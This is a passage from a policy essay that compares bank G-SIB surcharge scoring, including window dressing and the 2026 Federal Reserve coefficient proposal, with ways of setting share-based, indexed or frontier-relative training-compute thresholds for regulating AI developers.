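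A year-end fall may have causes other than the score, because taxes, contributions to deposit insurance and customers' own accounts also depend on year-end figures. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, separated the effect of the score by comparing banks that had more to gain from lowering it with banks that had less. Their data covered 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to 2022. The 15 banks with more to gain were usually within 40 points below a bucket boundary, and the other 55 were the comparison group.

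Before the surcharge, both groups reduced their derivatives by about 5% at year-end compared with the neighbouring quarters. After 2016, the second group's cuts stayed about the same, while those of the banks just below a boundary grew to more than 20% in 2019. After controlling for size, business model, capital and country, Naylor and colleagues attributed a cut of 8 percentage points to the scoring system. That comes to about €30 trillion of notional derivatives a year, around half of the total year-end fall and 5% of the world market. *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (2024), their summary published that July, gave a range of 3% to 5%.

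This is a large response for an indicator that makes up only a fifteenth of the score. If a bank with 600 basis points of the sample's derivatives cut them by a fifth, its final score would fall by about 8 basis points. That would lower its capital requirement by half a percentage point if it would otherwise have ended up just above a bucket boundary, but would not change the requirement if it was in the middle of a bucket.

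I find the comparison between the two groups convincing, because a bank's distance from a boundary has no obvious connection with taxes or customers' habits. But the data for the euro area's banks start only in 2014, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant in 2020 and 2021. Naylor and colleagues suggest this was partly because some of the 15 banks had moved away from the boundaries by then.

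Pliszka and Schlam found in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, a study published by the Bundesbank, that G-SIBs' year-end cuts and the reversals that followed were about twice as strong as those of other banks. But the Financial Services Forum, which represents the American G-SIBs, argues in *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing* that American data from 2018 to 2023 do not make a "clear, compelling, and incontrovertible case" for systematic window dressing. That is a demanding standard of proof, and data that begin in 2018 can't show how the banks behaved before the surcharge.

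### Averaging over the year

The usual remedy is to measure banks on more than one day. If a bank cuts an indicator by 20% for the last week of December, the year-end figure falls by the full 20%, an average of the four quarter-ends by 5%, an average of the twelve month-ends by 1.7% and an average of every day by 0.4%. The bank could lower the month-end average by the full 20% by repeating the cut every month, but at twelve times the cost. To lower the daily average by 20%, it would have to make a real reduction, keeping the indicator 20% lower on average throughout the year.

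The Basel Committee consulted banks on these options in March 2024. It preferred daily averages, according to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*.

Some evidence suggests that averaging works. Naylor and colleagues cite research on the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total exposures. Banks in the EU could calculate this ratio from their positions at the end of the quarter, while some other countries required daily averages. The EU banks withdrew from short-term lending markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks elsewhere.

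The United States may soon require averages too. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), proposed in March 2026, would have American G-SIBs calculate their scores from averages over the calendar year. They would use daily values for derivatives, for trading and available-for-sale securities, and for assets and liabilities within the financial system. The Federal Reserve chose these because banks can adjust them easily around a reporting date and already keep much of the daily data. Some other indicators would need only monthly values, to limit the cost of reporting. The proposal would also narrow the score bands for the American surcharge, so that a bank has less to gain from being just below a boundary.

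Averages work best if every firm in the sample reports them. If only American banks reported averages, the regulator would divide their full-year averages by a total that other banks had temporarily shrunk, and the American scores would be too high.

In a fast-growing industry, averaging also makes the scores less current. Suppose the regulator scores developers on the chips they have in use. A starts the year with 40 units and the others have 60 between them, and during the year A grows tenfold while the others grow fivefold. A's year-end score is 5,714, but if everyone grows at a steady rate, its score based on the year's average is only 5,118, because more of A's growth comes late in the year. Averaging over each quarter instead would reduce this error and still make a one-week cut fairly pointless.

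### What AI developers could do

No regulator scores AI developers by their shares yet, so nobody has observed how they respond. The possibilities below are inferences from how banks behave and from the arithmetic of shares.

**Timing a training run.** If the regulator counts each run in the year it finishes, A can delay its run from December to January to score zero for the old year and lower its score in later years. Suppose that every developer's yearly run is five times as large as its last and that the other four finish in December. A's 40-unit run then counts in the same year as 300 units from the others, so A scores 1,176 instead of 4,000. A year later, A has 200 units and the others have 1,500, so A scores 1,176 again. B scores 4,412 in both years.

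A might not have to delay its model by much. It could do nearly all the training in December and leave a small final stage for January. This would change the reported figure without changing the model, much as compression changes the figure banks report for derivatives. The regulator could prevent this by counting operations in the month when the chips perform them. Delaying the end of a run by two weeks would then move only two weeks of compute into the next year.

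**Renting compute through a partner.** A could pay another company to do some of A's training and report the compute as that company's own. If A moved 15 of its 40 units to a partner outside the sample, the total would fall to 85, A's score would fall to 2,941, and B would appear to be the largest developer at 3,529. If the partner were E, the total would stay at 100 and A would score 2,500, but E would rise from 500 to 2,000 and join the list. E would probably want A to pay it for being listed as well as for the training.

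Such a contract would be hard to spot, because the leading developers already rent many of their chips. The regulator could attribute compute to whichever company controls the finished model and check developers' figures against the cloud companies' records.

**Splitting the company.** If A divided itself into five companies with 8 units each, each would score 800 and none would be on the list. The other developers' scores would stay the same. If the five companies still had the same owner and could pool their chips for a large run, the regulator should add their compute together. New York's revenue test already counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates. But if the companies were independent, none of them could train a 40-unit model alone, and their lower scores would be justified.

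**Lobbying for a wider sample.** Adding companies to the sample lowers every existing member's score by the same percentage, so the developers already in it have a common interest in widening it. D would benefit from any addition, because even a tenth of a unit from a new member would bring D's score below 1,000. The developers could make a respectable case for including cloud companies or foreign laboratories, and they might be right. The regulator could make such changes harder to exploit by fixing the membership rule for several years at a time and publishing scores under both the old and new rules whenever it made a change.

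Banks already lobby over how regulators score them. In the United States, a second score uses fixed coefficients, partly so that a bank can predict its result. The Federal Reserve has proposed lowering most of those coefficients. *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* (Campbell, Flowers and colleagues, 2026), published by the Financial Services Forum, argues that the change would only partly correct for economic growth.

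## Fixed and indexed yardsticks: the American dispute and its lesson for AI

If a regulator divided each developer's compute by a fixed total from a past year, developers could not change one another's scores. American regulators have scored their largest banks this way since 2015, alongside the usual shares. But a bank's score then rises whenever the bank grows, even if its market share stays the same. The banks and the Federal Reserve's critics now disagree about how to correct for that.

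### Two scores for each bank

Each year, every large American bank calculates a "method 1" score, which is essentially the Basel Committee's score. A bank that qualifies as a G-SIB on this score must also calculate a "method 2" score. Each score leads to a surcharge, and the larger one applies.

Method 2 replaces the substitutability category with a measure of short-term wholesale funding, which is money that a bank borrows for short periods, mostly from other financial firms, and can lose quickly in a panic. For the other four categories, the bank multiplies each indicator by a fixed coefficient. Campbell and colleagues give the formula:

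coefficient = 2 × 10,000 × weight ÷ (average sample total for 2012 and 2013 × 1.335)

The 1.335 is the average number of dollars per euro from 2011 to 2013. This exchange rate is also fixed, so a stronger dollar raises an American bank's method 1 score but not its method 2 score.

The bank with constant exposures of €4,000 billion lost 49 points under method 1 between 2013 and 2024. Under method 2, its size would contribute 241 points to its score in both years, if we ignore exchange rates and use the end-2013 total in place of the two-year average.

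The funding measure has worked differently so far. The bank divides its short-term wholesale funding by its risk-weighted assets and multiplies the result by 350, so a ratio of 40% gives 140 points. If the bank also had 500 points from the other categories, its method 2 score would be 640. The method 2 surcharge starts at 1% for scores from 130 to 229 and rises by half a percentage point for every 100 points above that, so this bank's surcharge would be 3.5%. If its method 1 score were 355, method 1 would require only 2%, and the higher surcharge of 3.5% would apply. In the Federal Reserve's baseline estimates, method 2 determines the surcharge for all eight American G-SIBs.

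The Federal Reserve froze the coefficients to make the scores predictable. Under method 1, a bank that sells a business can't be sure how far its score will fall. Under method 2, the score depends only on the bank's own figures, so the bank can work out in advance what the sale would save.

### Ten years without an update

The Federal Reserve knew in 2015 that economic growth could raise method 2 scores without any increase in systemic risk, and said it would review the coefficients periodically. It also considered adjusting them automatically for growth, but worried that scores would then rise in a recession and banks would need more capital. It did not change the coefficients for more than ten years.

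This made little difference at first, because the two scores moved largely in parallel until 2019. During the pandemic, the banks' balance sheets grew unusually fast. From the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, according to the Federal Reserve, the eight banks' method 2 scores rose by 18% in aggregate while their method 1 scores fell by 3%. Both the American banks and the rest of the sample had grown a great deal.

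Campbell and colleagues calculate that if a bank had kept a constant share of the global total, its size score under method 2 would have risen by 29% since the calibration. The sample's exposures grew by much more in euros, mostly because the euro fell against the dollar.

### The proposal of March 2026

In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed dividing the frozen coefficients by 1.2, which would lower them by a sixth. It based the 1.2 on the gap of about 20 percentage points that had opened between the two methods since 2019.

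From then on, it would lower the coefficients every year in line with growth in the three-year average of nominal GDP, the value of everything the economy produces at current prices. If the rule took effect in 2027, the adjustment in 2028 would be average GDP for 2025 to 2027 divided by average GDP for 2024 to 2026. A bank whose indicators grew as fast as this average would keep the same score. If the average fell, the coefficients would stay the same, so a recession wouldn't push scores up.

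The proposal would also measure short-term funding in dollars instead of as a ratio, and reduce its weight from about 30% of the eight banks' combined score to the 20% that the Federal Reserve originally intended. The score bands would be only 20 points wide, and each would add a tenth of a percentage point to the surcharge. In the example above, the 500 points would become 417. If funding made up a fifth of the bank's new score, the total would be 521 and the surcharge would be 2.7% instead of 3.5%.

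The Federal Reserve also asked for comments on using consumer prices as the index instead. Consumer prices rose by 34% between December 2015 and December 2024, so the immediate cut would be larger than under the proposal. Later cuts would probably be smaller, because prices tend to rise more slowly than nominal GDP. The score of a bank that grew at the same rate as the economy would then rise gradually.

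The table shows the Federal Reserve's estimates for the proposal and the alternatives. Every estimate includes the same changes to the funding measure and the other indicators.

| How the coefficients change | Method 2 scores, in aggregate | Surcharges, in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by 1.2 (the proposal) | −22% | −10% |
| Adjust for consumer prices since 2015 | −30% | −18% |
| Update to the latest global totals | −17% | −2.4% |
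| Adjust for growth of the "reference bank" | −33% | −22% |

The Federal Reserve originally calibrated the surcharge against the reference bank, a large bank just below G-SIB status. It based this last option on three such banks, whose method 2 scores had outgrown their method 1 scores by 40% since 2015.

The proposal was still not final at the start of December 2026. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected to finalise the surcharge shortly, together with wider changes to capital rules, but gave no date (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). She expected a vote on the wider rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026). Bankers and lawyers no longer expect major changes to the text, according to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026).

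### How much growth to take out

The banks want a much larger cut. In a joint letter, the Financial Services Forum and Bank Policy Institute (2026) ask the Federal Reserve to divide the coefficients by 1.91 instead of 1.2. American nominal GDP grew by the same factor between the end of 2012 and the end of 2025, from $16.4 trillion to $31.4 trillion. Campbell and colleagues estimate that the average surcharge would fall from 2.7% to 2.3% under the proposal and to 1.7% with a full adjustment for GDP. Method 1 alone would give 1.4%.

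The two associations object that the Federal Reserve uses GDP for future years but an indirect measure for past ones, the gap between two scores. They also object to the starting date, since nominal GDP had already grown by about 34% between 2012 and 2019. They add that the proposed coefficients reflect data only up to the end of 2024. If the yearly adjustments began from the rule's effective date, nothing would correct for growth between the end of 2024 and that date.

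The objection about the gap in the timetable seems right, and the Federal Reserve could easily close that gap. The starting date matters less than the associations suggest, at least for the measure the Federal Reserve chose. The two scores moved together before 2019, so the difference between them is also about 20 points if one starts at the end of 2014. The main disagreement is over whether to use that difference or GDP.

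The banks' reasoning doesn't clearly support using GDP. Campbell and colleagues praise the Basel method because growth that all banks share shouldn't raise any bank's score. That supports updating the global totals, but in dollars those totals have grown much more slowly than the American economy. By the Federal Reserve's estimates, using the latest totals would lower the coefficients by less on average than the proposal would, and by far less than dividing by 1.91.

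Risk.net's *Surcharge of the light-touch brigade* criticises the proposal for going beyond this update. It argues that hardly anyone could have objected to updating the totals, but that the Federal Reserve chose a cut unrelated to them. The proposal and the update differ fairly little in their effect on scores but much more in their effect on capital, where the proposal saves the banks 10% and the update 2.4%. This is probably partly because the savings from an update would go mainly to banks with few risk-weighted assets, for which a lower surcharge percentage saves less capital. One bank's surcharge would rise slightly.

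The article's greater concern is the yearly indexing. If the Federal Reserve had indexed the coefficients to GDP from 2015, they would have been 39.4% lower by 2025. Together with the changes to the funding measure, the lower coefficients would have cut total scores by 43.4%, more than any option in the table.

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, questions where the 1.2 came from. Better Markets (2026) quotes Bowman's testimony of June 2026, in which she called the 2019 starting date a "compromise" that she needed to win her colleagues' support. She said starting in 2015 would have lowered capital requirements further than some of them wanted. An earlier start would have made almost no difference as measured by the gap between the two scores, so she may have had GDP or another measure in mind. Better Markets argues that a court could strike down a rule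 whose published reasoning differs from the real reasoning, and it wants the Federal Reserve to publish its analysis or propose the cut again.

### Whether systemic risk is relative

The Federal Reserve defends indexing on the grounds that systemic risk is "inherently a relative concept". Assets of $4 trillion were equivalent to 24% of American GDP at the end of 2012 and 13% at the end of 2025. The failure of a bank that size would still be very expensive today, but other firms could absorb the losses and take over its customers more easily than in 2012, and the government would have more tax revenue to pay for a rescue.

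Better Markets thinks the surcharges should go up because the failure of a G-SIB would do significant and growing damage to the economy. It starts from the purpose of the surcharge, which is to make the expected damage from a G-SIB's failure equal to that from an ordinary bank's. Expected damage is the probability of failure multiplied by the damage if it happens, so a G-SIB whose failure would do five times as much damage needs enough capital to make failure a fifth as likely.

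The result depends heavily on which ordinary bank the regulator uses as its reference. When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank collapsed in March 2023, the government invoked an emergency exception for systemic risk, although neither was a G-SIB. Better Markets concludes that the Federal Reserve should reassess its reference bank. If the system cannot tolerate the failure of a bank that size, the Federal Reserve should compare G-SIBs with a smaller one, and every G-SIB would need more capital.

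This is a good argument for higher surcharges, but it doesn't show that the coefficients should stay frozen. If prices and every bank's balance sheet doubled, frozen coefficients would double the banks' scores even though the banks had not grown in real terms. Better Markets supports indexing to GDP if it lowers the coefficients by no more than 2% a year.

They want the cap because of the economic cycle. American law directs regulators to seek capital requirements that rise in good times and fall in bad ones. In a boom, GDP grows quickly, so uncapped indexing would lower the coefficients fastest just as banks were taking on more risk. The Federal Reserve's rule against raising coefficients applies only in a slump. With the cap, however, if GDP and the banks both grew by 5% a year, scores would still rise by about 2.9% a year, or a third over a decade, and the old dispute would slowly return.

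Indexing to GDP also has an advantage over shares. If all the banks in the sample grew twice as fast as the economy, their shares would stay the same, but their GDP-indexed scores would rise. A regulator worried that the banking system as a whole has become too large for the economy could see that growth in the indexed scores, but not in the shares that method 1 uses.

### Five developers after tenfold growth

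American banks and their critics are arguing about an 18% rise over five years. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, and at that rate it rises by 18% in a little over five weeks.

Suppose again that all five invented developers grow tenfold, which takes about 17 months at that rate. At their recent average rates, consumer prices would rise by about 5% in that time and nominal GDP by about 7%. The table shows the developers' scores if the regulator freezes the original total of 100 units and then adjusts it by each index. The last column assumes that the world's AI compute also grows tenfold.

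| Developer | Score at the start | Frozen total | Indexed to consumer prices | Indexed to nominal GDP | Indexed to total AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 40,000 | 38,095 | 37,383 | 4,000 |
| B | 3,000 | 30,000 | 28,571 | 28,037 | 3,000 |
| C | 1,500 | 15,000 | 14,286 | 14,019 | 1,500 |
| D | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,524 | 9,346 | 1,000 |
| E | 500 | 5,000 | 4,762 | 4,673 | 500 |

The choice between consumer prices and GDP would be worth billions of dollars to the banks, but it makes almost no difference here because either index removes only a few percent of the growth. On the American surcharge scale, A's 4,000 points would mean a surcharge of 20% and its 40,000 points a surcharge of 200%, so a regulator couldn't use such a scale for long with any of the first three yardsticks.

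With a single indicator, a frozen score is just a measure of compute in different units. A cut-off of 1,000 points means 10 units of compute this year and every year after. E would reach it in about five months, when its compute had doubled. New York's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is also a fixed amount of compute.

A frozen total would solve several of the problems that shares create. F could enter with 25 units and score 2,500 without lowering anyone else's score, so D would stay on the list. If A, C, D and E hid a tenth of their compute, B's score wouldn't rise. If the regulator charged $1 million per point, an extra unit would cost every developer $100 million, including A, which would pay only $59 million under shares. If all five developers grew fivefold, their combined bill would rise from $10 billion to $50 billion instead of staying the same.

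Copying the American combination of scores would lose some of this. A bank needs at least 130 points on method 1 before its method 2 score counts. If an AI regulator likewise required a share of at least 1,000 before counting the frozen score, E, with its share of 500, would stay off the list however high its frozen score rose. To avoid that, the regulator would have to list a developer if either score was high enough.

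### Choosing an index for compute

In general, the indexed score is

score = 10,000 × x ÷ (X₀ × I)

where x is the developer's compute now, X₀ is the frozen total and I is the growth of the index since then. If the regulator uses the sample's own total as the index, X₀ × I is simply today's total, and the score is an ordinary share again. The regulator gets rid of the effect of growth but brings back the effects of entry, exit and misreporting.

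An index from outside the sample would avoid some of that. If all AI computing grew 4.1-fold a year, as Kumar and Manning expect, it would grow about 7.5-fold in the time the five developers grew tenfold, and A's score would rise from 4,000 to about 5,300. That rise would show that the developers' training had outgrown AI computing in general, which their shares of a five-member sample can't show. F's entry would have little effect on the index if F used only a small part of the world's compute.

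But the result depends strongly on the index. If the regulator chose as the index the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, which Epoch AI estimates is growing 2.5 times a year, A would score about 10,800. Both indices sound reasonable, yet after less than a year and a half one gives A twice the score of the other. By comparison, the banks' preferred divisor of 1.91 is about 1.6 times the Federal Reserve's 1.2 and covers thirteen years of growth.

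There is also no official figure for total AI compute. The US government publishes GDP regularly, and both the banks and the Federal Reserve rely on it. Epoch AI has two estimates of total compute for the end of 2025, and one is a third higher than the other. A regulator would have to collect the data itself or persuade developers, cloud companies and chip makers to accept an outside estimate that affects their scores.

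Smoothing the index over three years, as the Federal Reserve plans to do with GDP, would also lower developers' scores when compute growth slowed, even if their shares stayed the same. Suppose that total compute grows fivefold a year and then slows to doubling, and that all developers grow at the same rate as the total. Yearly totals of 1, 5 and 25 average 10.3. A year later, the latest three totals are 5, 25 and 50, which average 26.7. The smoothed index has grown 2.6-fold while the total has only doubled, so A's score falls from 4,000 to 3,100. It falls again to about 2,830 the following year and stays there. GDP growth changes too little from year to year for this to matter much to banks.

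The timing of updates matters just as much. EconoTimes reports that the Federal Reserve is separately developing a proposal to index other fixed-dollar thresholds in its rules every five years. Bowman said some of them hadn't changed in four decades. Compute that grows fivefold a year grows more than 3,000-fold in five years, so an AI regulator would need to write the adjustment into the rule and apply it at least once a year. A vague promise to review the numbers, like the one the Federal Reserve made in 2015, would not be enough.

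### Why cheaper training pushes the other way

Every index so far lowers the points a developer gets for a unit of compute. Lowering the points per dollar of assets makes sense for banks, because inflation makes a dollar worth less each year, but a unit of training compute becomes more useful each year as training methods improve.

If training to a given level of capability takes a third as much compute after a year, which is towards the cautious end of the estimates, E's 5 units can then train a model that would have taken 15 units before. On a frozen scale, E still scores 500. To keep a point worth the same amount of capability, the regulator would have to triple the coefficient, and E would score 1,500 without using any more compute. The 1,000-point cut-off would fall from 10 units to 3.3 after one year and 1.1 after two.

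The higher coefficient should apply only to new training. Newer methods don't improve a model trained two years ago unless its developer trains it further. The regulator would therefore multiply each year's compute by that year's coefficient.

Both effects occurred during the 17 months of tenfold growth. If efficiency tripled each year, it would rise about 4.8-fold in that time, and A's score on a scale fixed in terms of capability would be about 190,000 instead of 40,000. Indexing to GDP would lower the 40,000 to 37,383, a small change in the wrong direction.

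Efficiency gains affect a share less, because an improvement that every developer makes cancels out, just as equal growth does. But some developers have better methods than others, and nobody outside the companies knows by how much. To know whether to raise or lower the coefficient, the regulator would first have to decide whether it is measuring capability or relative size.

Adjusting upwards would also be much harder than indexing to GDP, because the published estimates don't rule out an improvement of either 3 or 10 times a year, which over three years comes to 27-fold or 1,000-fold. A single coefficient would overstate what the smaller developers can do if large training runs gain the most, as MIT FutureTech's experiments suggest.

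A regulator could instead reset the coefficient from test results. It could choose a fixed set of tests and record each year the least compute used for any new model that passed them. If that figure fell from 10 units to 4, the regulator would multiply the coefficient by 2.5. One unusually efficient developer could then change everyone's score, so the regulator might prefer to use the second- or third-lowest figure. But once it had test results for every important model, it could regulate the models that passed and use compute only to decide which ones to test.

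### What the harm depends on

The choice of yardstick depends on whether the harm that the regulator wants to prevent grows with a developer's size relative to the economy, its size relative to its rivals, or what its models can do.

If A's bankruptcy would leave thousands of businesses without a service they rely on, the size of the economy matters much as it does with banks, because an economy twice as large can bear the same loss more easily. It would then be reasonable to index the developer's revenue, or the sales of the businesses that depend on it, to GDP, but not its compute, which can grow tenfold while revenue and sales barely change.

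If the worry is that A's customers would have nowhere else to go, A's size relative to its rivals matters more. A share measures that, unlike a frozen score of 40,000.

Neither comparison helps much if one of A's models could give someone instructions for making a biological weapon. A rise in GDP doesn't reduce the number of people who might die, and neither does B training a similar model. The case for a fixed yardstick is much stronger for this kind of harm than it is for banks, and the compute threshold should fall as it takes less compute to train an equally capable model.

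## Thresholds that move with the frontier

A compute threshold can also follow the industry without anyone adding up a sample. The regulator finds the largest model trained so far and covers every model that comes close to it. Kumar and Manning call this a frontier-connected threshold. In their example, the regulator records the largest existing model at the start of each three-month period, and its rules apply to any model trained in that period with at least a tenth as much compute.

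If L is the training compute of the largest model, the rule covers a model with compute x when

x ≥ L ÷ 10

If each of the five invented developers puts its whole year's compute into one model, A's 40 units set the threshold at 4 units, so the rule covers all five, even E with its 5 units.

Dividing both sides of the rule by the sample total shows that it covers every developer whose share is at least a tenth of the leader's, which at the start means 400 bp. But the regulator doesn't need the total, only a reliable figure for the largest model and each developer's figure for its own model. When F enters with 25 units, the line stays at 4 and D remains covered, whereas F's entry pushed D off the list under the share cut-off of 1,000 bp. The rule also doesn't limit the number of firms covered. It would cover all of twenty equally large developers, though each would have a share of only 500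 bp.

Growth common to all developers still cancels out. If all five grow tenfold, the threshold rises from 4 to 40 and the rule covers the same five as before.

### Forecasting how many models each rule would cover

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training compute is currently the best measure for identifying models that deserve a closer look, because a regulator can measure it early and outsiders can verify it. But as training runs grow, a fixed compute threshold catches more models every year. Kumar and Manning tried to estimate how many more, and to determine whether a moving threshold would avoid the problem.

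They began with Epoch AI's database of notable models, which has compute estimates for about 450 of them. A model is notable if, for example, it has over 1,000 citations or cost more than $1 million to train. They used the 296 entries from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024, because Epoch takes some months to add new models.

Their simulation starts from all the compute used for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assume that 40% of it goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes into research and into running finished models. Estimates of this split vary widely, and one of Epoch's own economic models puts training at 90% in 2024.

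The simulation then divides the training compute among models of different sizes. This split has been fairly regular in past data. In 2023, about 90% of the compute went into models at least a tenth the size of the largest, Gemini Ultra, and 8.6% into models between a hundredth and a tenth of its size. Kumar and Manning assume that each tenfold band of sizes will continue to get between 8 and 12.6 times as much compute as the band below it.

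They convert these relative sizes into FLOP using the "largest model share", the percentage of a year's training compute that goes into the largest single model. This share varied between 10% and 46% in recent years, apart from 2018, when an image-recognition model took 78%, which they treat as an outlier. For 2025 to 2028, they run the simulation 1,000 times and draw the share at random in each run, mostly between 5% and 50%, with a median of about 16%. Each run fills each band with randomly chosen models until the band's compute runs out.

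The table shows the medians, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Year | All models above 10²⁵ FLOP by year-end | All models above 10²⁶ FLOP by year-end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

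The gap between 165 and 15 is partly due to how models are counted. The first two columns include every model ever released, while the last includes only one year's releases. The median forecast for annual releases above 10²⁵ FLOP is 22 models in 2025 and 48 in 2028. That is still a large increase, and it would add to a regulator's work, because someone has to read the safety reports for each new model.

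Not all 165 models would fall under European law. Some developers may release models only outside the EU, and the law may not count video generators as general-purpose AI. But companies that modify someone else's model might also have duties, which would add to the number.

### Why the moving count stays level

The level forecast follows largely from the assumptions. If each tenfold band gets exactly ten times as much compute as the band below, the models up to a given size use a fraction of the year's compute equal to that size divided by L. A narrow band of sizes from m to m + dm then gets T × dm ÷ L of the year's total T, enough for T × dm ÷ (L × m) models. Adding up the bands from L ÷ 10 to L gives

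number of models ≈ (T ÷ L) × ln 10 = 2.3 ÷ largest model share

The formula depends on the total T only through its ratio to L, so the growth rate of compute doesn't affect the result. When the largest model's share is at its median of 16%, the formula gives between 14 and 15 models, almost exactly the published forecast. The 90% range for that share, about 6% to 41%, gives between 6 and 38 models, close to the 6 to 35 spanned by the published intervals together.

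Kumar and Manning draw the share from the same distribution every year, so nothing in their method makes the median rise or fall over time. They expect more developers to join the frontier, so they make low shares more likely than in the past, but they apply the same adjustment to all four years. If the largest run's share instead fell steadily from 20% to 10%, the count would rise from about 12 to 23.

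Actual counts rose and then fell, with the database containing 7 models from 2020 that were within a factor of ten of the largest, 19 from 2021, 16 from 2022 and 11 from 2023. When Kumar and Manning ran their simulation for those years, all four counts were within the 90% intervals, which they take as considerable evidence that the forecast will hold. I give it less weight than they do because the intervals were wide (5 to 34 in 2021) and they had used the same years to build the simulation.

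The formula also shows that uncertainty about growth in total compute matters much more for a fixed threshold than for one that moves with the frontier. Epoch's figure of 2.5-fold yearly growth in the computing power of AI chips sold is well below 4.1, though it measures something different. If total compute grew that slowly, far fewer models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP by 2028, but the number near the frontier would hardly change.

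### The forecast so far

By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it couldn't rule out. The simulation's medians are 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025, which gives 34 for mid-2025, so the forecast was almost exactly right. But Kumar and Manning already knew of about 30 such models when they published the forecast in April 2025.

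The medians for the end of 2026, 77 and 24, would be a better test, but Epoch's list runs only to mid-2025. Getting from 33 to 77 would take 44 more models in 18 months, or between two and three a month. That pace is plausible, since Epoch counted six in two months in early 2025. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ in the coming months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives some evidence of a slower pace, because it counted fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024 in every major region, although Epoch, its source, was still adding entries.

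The forecast for 10²⁶ FLOP is harder to check. Epoch lists two models above that threshold, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and its estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Grok 4 brings the total to at least three. Several leading closed models of 2026 have no public compute figures, so there could easily be 24 models above the threshold by now, or half as many.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a competing forecast of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. It starts from investment in the largest training run rather than from total compute. But both forecasts extrapolate from the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

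Epoch and Kumar and Manning disagree more about the moving threshold. Epoch finds a historical median of 3 models a year with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. It extrapolates a weak upward trend to 11 models in 2030. That trend implies about 7 in 2026, about half of Kumar and Manning's 15. Part of the difference probably comes from Epoch's longer period, which starts in 2010, when developers trained far fewer large models. Epoch also counts a model and its later refinements as one.

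For 2025, Epoch's estimates put six models above a tenth of the largest training run: Grok-3, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and GPT-5. Five others on its list, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, have no numerical estimate, so either forecast could be right.

### Relative definitions in law

The EU's AI Act already defines its most heavily regulated models by comparison with the frontier. It places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", mainly those with high-impact capabilities. Recital 111 describes these as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" models. The European Commission's questions and answers on the Act specify that this means the most advanced models at any given time, and that a less advanced model can also pose systemic risks, for example by reaching a very large number of users.

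Article 51 turns the comparison into a fixed number by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). That number was close to what the relative definition implied when European lawmakers agreed on the Act in December 2023. The largest model then, Gemini Ultra, was trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the threshold was a fifth of the frontier. The threshold is a fiftieth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

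Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, suggest applying the definition through tests instead. The regulator would choose a reference model on the border of being covered, and any model that scored at least as well would have high-impact capabilities. They illustrate this with four public tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, and use a statistical method to work out the weights:

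score = 2.60t₁ + 3.27t₂ + 2.30t₃ + 1.98t₄ − 5.25

Here t₁ to t₄ are the fractions of questions the model answers correctly on the four tests, in the order above. With GPT-4o as the reference, the threshold is 0.99. A hypothetical model that got 70%, 45%, 60% and 85% on the four tests would score 1.10, just above the threshold. To save money, developers would run the cheapest test first and stop if their model did badly.

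Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the tests and the threshold every six months. If the threshold rose, some models would lose their high-impact status. The imaginary model might be one of the first, even though its capabilities would not have changed. The regulator would also still have to make the main decision, which is to define the most advanced group of models before choosing a reference.

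The American AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 was a set of export controls that the Trump administration later withdrew. It restricted the trained parameters of closed models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, but exempted any that were less powerful than the best open-weight model. This exemption makes sense for export controls, because there is little point in keeping a model from a foreign buyer who can download a better one. It would work poorly for safety testing. If C's 15-unit model were the best open-weight model, the testing rule would cover only A and B, and if A released its own model's weights, it would cover nobody.

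### Updating a fixed number

A legislature can set a fixed threshold and assign someone to update it. Under Article 51, the Commission must amend the 10²⁵ figure when necessary for it to reflect the state of the art. It does this by delegated act, which lets it change details of a law without passing a new one. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, but sets no date.

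The Commission has been slow to use this power. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported an update, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which draws on an internal note, lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. By April, according to Bertuzzi, the Commission still had not committed to a change. The National Law Review explains that the EU's July 2026 amendments postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems but left the rules for general-purpose models on their original timetable.

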